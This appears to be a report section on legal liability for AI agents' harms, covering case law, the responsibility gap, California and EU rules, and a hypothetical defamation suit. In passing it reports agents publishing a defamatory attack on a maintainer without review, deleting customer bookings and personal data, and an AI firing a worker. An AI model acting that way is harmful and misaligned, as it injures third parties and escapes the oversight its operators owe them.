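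## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

Identifying an agent's operator gives an injured person somebody to complain to, but it doesn't establish that the operator has to pay. An operator who neither ordered nor foresaw an act can object that blaming them would be unfair. Philosophers were debating that objection two decades before OpenClaw existed.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine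 does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so no manual can describe them in advance, and it fits neither case. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system worked as designed, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias adds that society can't do without such machines, and that people often can't supervise them because they may work too fast or have more information than their supervisors.

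The main reply is that whoever chooses to run such a machine accepts the risk. A dog's owner knows that dogs bite, even without being able to predict whom this one will bite. An operator who lets an agent publish articles the operator hasn't read should likewise know that language models make things up, even if no one can predict whom the articles will harm. Matthias partly agrees, and allows in his footnotes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. But he doesn't think general knowledge of the risk is enough, because a statistic about how most lifts perform can't rule out an error by a particular lift.

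The reply is more convincing for agents than for lifts. An operator can require approval before an agent posts in public, and then does not need to predict what it will write. An OpenClaw agent also stores much of what it learns in plain text files that the operator can read, though nobody can be sure how the model will act on them. Society also had no need for MJ Rathbun's blog, whatever may be true of medical diagnosis.

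Matthias's argument still holds when an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect and everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Even then, the law can make somebody pay without blaming them, as it often does with makers of defective products. Matthias mentions insurance and taxes as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its prescription system is an early example of insurance covering an agent.

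### Blame on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the wrong person can be blamed when a highly automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, the human nearest to the system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. But the control room had no direct indicator for the level of some of the cooling water, so the operators inferred it from a tank and got it wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the automatic system suddenly handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring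 it. All 228 people on board died. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been disabled.

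These few famous accidents can't show how often the wrong party is blamed, and Elish is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the blame fell on the manufacturer, after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The fault took a long time to discover, and the technicians had no way to see it.

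An engineer approving her fortieth agent-written change of the day is in a similar position to those pilots. She is formally in charge, but her employer gives her more changes to check than she can read. MJ Rathbun's operator is a poor example of a crumple zone, because the operator could have read the agent's posts and had told it not to ask.

### From the agent to a defendant

An AI agent is not a legal person and can't be sued, so anyone bringing a claim has to sue a person or company behind it. In law, "agent" already meant a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software isn't an agent in that sense, though the company that provides it may be.

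The usual routes differ by party:

| Party | Main route | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Negligence | The operator didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Operator's employer | Agency, in the form of liability for employees | An employee was at fault while doing their job |
| Model developer or software maker | Product liability or negligence | The product was defective or its maker careless, and this caused the harm |
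| Company whose agent deals with customers | Contract or misrepresentation | The company broke a promise or misled the customer |
| Platform | Contract or negligence | The platform broke its own terms or a duty of its own |

A customer can often choose among several of these options, but a stranger has fewer because she has no contract with any of the parties and may not have relied on anything the agent wrote.

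### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, was an easy case by these standards. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay the difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently allowed the chatbot to give him inaccurate information, and that he lost money by relying on it. He received $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

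Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that "in effect" the airline was claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The case became famous for that defence, though Air Canada may not have meant to make it. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

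In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), introducing the case to other legal scholars, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Both descriptions are fair, since a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind higher courts and the chatbot only answered questions on its owner's website. The decision supports a customer well when they rely on a company's agent, but it offers little guidance when an agent attacks a stranger on somebody else's site.

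### Workday and the meaning of "agent"

*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether a company that supplies AI to employers can be liable for what the AI does. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's applicant-screening software and didn't get any of them. He was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

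The main US law against job discrimination, Title VII, treats "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing supported the allegation that it recruited candidates. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

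Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the employer made the decision. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

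An employer can't see how Workday's software ranks people, so it is debatable whether the employer controls Workday as agency law requires. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that it does, because a principal needs only the right to control an agent and doesn't have to use it. The employer can cancel the contract, switch off features or overrule a rejection. The right to cancel is weak evidence of control, since customers of almost any service have it, but the power to overrule individual decisions is much closer to a manager's control over a recruiter.

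Chang also finds support in California's October 2025 regulations, under which an employer's agent includes someone who carries out a traditional function of the employer through an automated system. Chang treats Judge Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent sources of the same idea. But the regulations and the latest version of Mobley's complaint both came after Lin's order, so the regulators and lawyers may have taken the idea from it.

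In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim in a nationwide collective action. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period the action covers, though that figure doesn't measure how many people applied. In an order of 22 June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint go ahead and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on one part of the age claim. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that both sides were still gathering evidence.

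No court has found that Workday discriminated, or even that it was the employers' agent. At this stage the judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Workday denies them. A Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". Whether employers had full control may depend on how they used the tools. Chang argues that if recruiters almost never overrule a recommendation, it has the same weight as a rejection. People who approve an agent's requests all day do tend to stop reading them.

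The theory is also narrower than its name suggests. It works against Workday because Title VII mentions agents, and the laws behind other kinds of claim may not. Chang thinks it wouldn't cover a company that only publishes a model for anyone to download, because an employer that runs the model itself hasn't delegated anything to the publisher.

### What California has ruled out

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The State Assembly approved the final text of the law, Assembly Bill 316, by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

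The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It doesn't itself make anybody liable, so an injured person still has to prove a case under some other rule, such as the general one summarised by the California Legislature (2025), which makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

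Matthias's argument therefore survives in California, but only as a claim that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do what it did. A defendant can no longer use the defence that the agent acted by itself. Each published incident makes the remaining claim harder to believe. Before February 2026, an operator could plausibly have said that an agent attacking a maintainer was unheard of.

In 2026, California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Luna's dismissal of a shop worker that August is a good test of what such a ban covers, because Luna made the decision but wanted a person to break the news. Someone who only delivers the news hasn't made the decision, whereas a manager who reads the record and agrees has. It is less clear whether a manager who clicks "approve" without reading anything has made it. If a click were enough, the ban would mostly put managers in Elish's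 crumple zone, where they take the blame for decisions the AI made.

### Moltbook's terms

Contracts can settle some of these questions in advance, usually in the drafter's favour. Moltbook revised its terms within days of its sale to Meta in March 2026. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, quotes the new terms as giving agents no legal rights and making users fully responsible for what their agents do. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, users are "solely responsible" whether their agents "act autonomously or otherwise", even for acts the users did not intend.

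Moltbook's terms go further than negligence law, since they make an operator responsible to Moltbook even if the operator took every precaution. But the terms are a contract only between Moltbook and its users. A stranger whom an agent defames on the site never agreed to them, so they can't take away any claim she has against Moltbook, and she probably can't enforce them against the operator either. They mainly help Moltbook pass on the cost to the operator if somebody sues it. Moltbook also accepts users from the age of 13, and courts in many places won't hold a child to a contract like this.

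### The European Union and Singapore

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who couldn't prove how an AI had come to harm them. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Claims based on fault still depend on the law of each member state.

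The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive still leaves out many of the harms that agents have done so far. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent wiped her family photographs might have a claim, but a company like PocketOS, which lost its customers' bookings, would not. The directive also excludes damage to reputation, as well as free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may include some agent software.

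The EU's AI Act imposes duties meant to prevent harm rather than compensating people after it happens. A deployer, roughly what this report calls an operator, must follow the instructions for a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Hiring software counts as high-risk. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

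The Act's disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. But the Act doesn't count a person using AI for private, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent may have no duties under it.

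Singapore published a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, decide which people are accountable for it, and require human approval at significant points. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it isn't an offence, but a judge deciding whether an operator took reasonable care may look at what guidance like this recommended at the time.

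### An article that nobody ordered

Suppose an agent like MJ Rathbun publishes an article falsely claiming that Dana, a volunteer maintainer in California, takes bribes to reject code. The agent's operator had told it to blog about its work but did not request or read this article.

Under US law, Dana would have to show that the article makes a false statement of fact about her, that other people saw it and that it damaged her reputation. The bribery claim is a false statement of fact, but calling her a gatekeeper would probably count as opinion. She would also have to show that a defendant was at fault. An agent has no legal state of mind, so its reasons for writing the article don't determine whether a defendant was at fault.

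Her strongest case is against the operator, if she can find out who it is. As a private person, she would need to prove at least negligence, and could point to the instructions that encouraged confrontation and the lack of any check before publication. California law bars the operator from arguing in its defence that the agent acted autonomously. The operator would probably argue instead that it could not have foreseen a false accusation of bribery from an agent set up to fix bugs. That argument is less persuasive since MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh.

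Dana's position is much weaker if a court decides that she is a public figure, which it might do if she is well known in a public dispute about her project. She would then have to prove that the operator knew the article was false or had serious doubts about its truth. An operator who never read it would have had no such knowledge or doubts. She could argue that publishing an agent's work unread is reckless, but courts usually look for doubts about the particular statement. Matthias's responsibility gap is close to a legal gap here, because the rule depends on what the speaker believed and no person wrote the statement.

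Once Dana sends a complaint, the operator knows about the article. Under an old rule in US defamation law, someone who knowingly leaves a defamatory notice on their own property can be liable as if they had put it up. It is uncertain how far a court would extend that rule to an agent's website, but an operator who reads the complaint and leaves the article online is in a far worse position than one who takes it down that day.

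If the operator ran the agent as part of a job, Dana could also sue the employer, which would be liable for an employee's negligence at work. The employer would probably argue that the agent was a private hobby. It could be unclear whether it was if, for example, an engineer ran it on a company computer to fix a program that the company uses.

The model developer has more money than most operators, but Dana would have to establish whose model wrote the article, then show that the developer was careless or the model defective. Product liability has traditionally covered injuries and damaged property, not reputations, and the developer would blame the operator's instructions. It would also cite *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a man. Chang stresses that the journalist had chosen the prompt, read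 the answer and recognised within about 90 minutes that it was false. Nobody read the article about Dana before it was published, so *Walters* is a weaker precedent for agents than for chatbots.

A claim against the makers of the agent software looks even weaker. If the software was OpenClaw, its template file includes an instruction for agents to check with their operator before posting in public, and this operator told the agent not to check. An open-source licence that disclaims liability wouldn't bind Dana because she never accepted it, but she would still have to persuade a court that volunteers who give away software owe a duty of care to everyone its users' agents might write about.

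The company hosting the article is the easiest party to find, but it is among the hardest to sue. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others publish on them. Congress wrote it in 1996 with human authors in mind, but the host would presumably argue that the operator counts as the author. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly. In either place, Dana's best first step may be to ask the host to remove the article, since the host can do that without deciding whether the operator or the agent was to blame.
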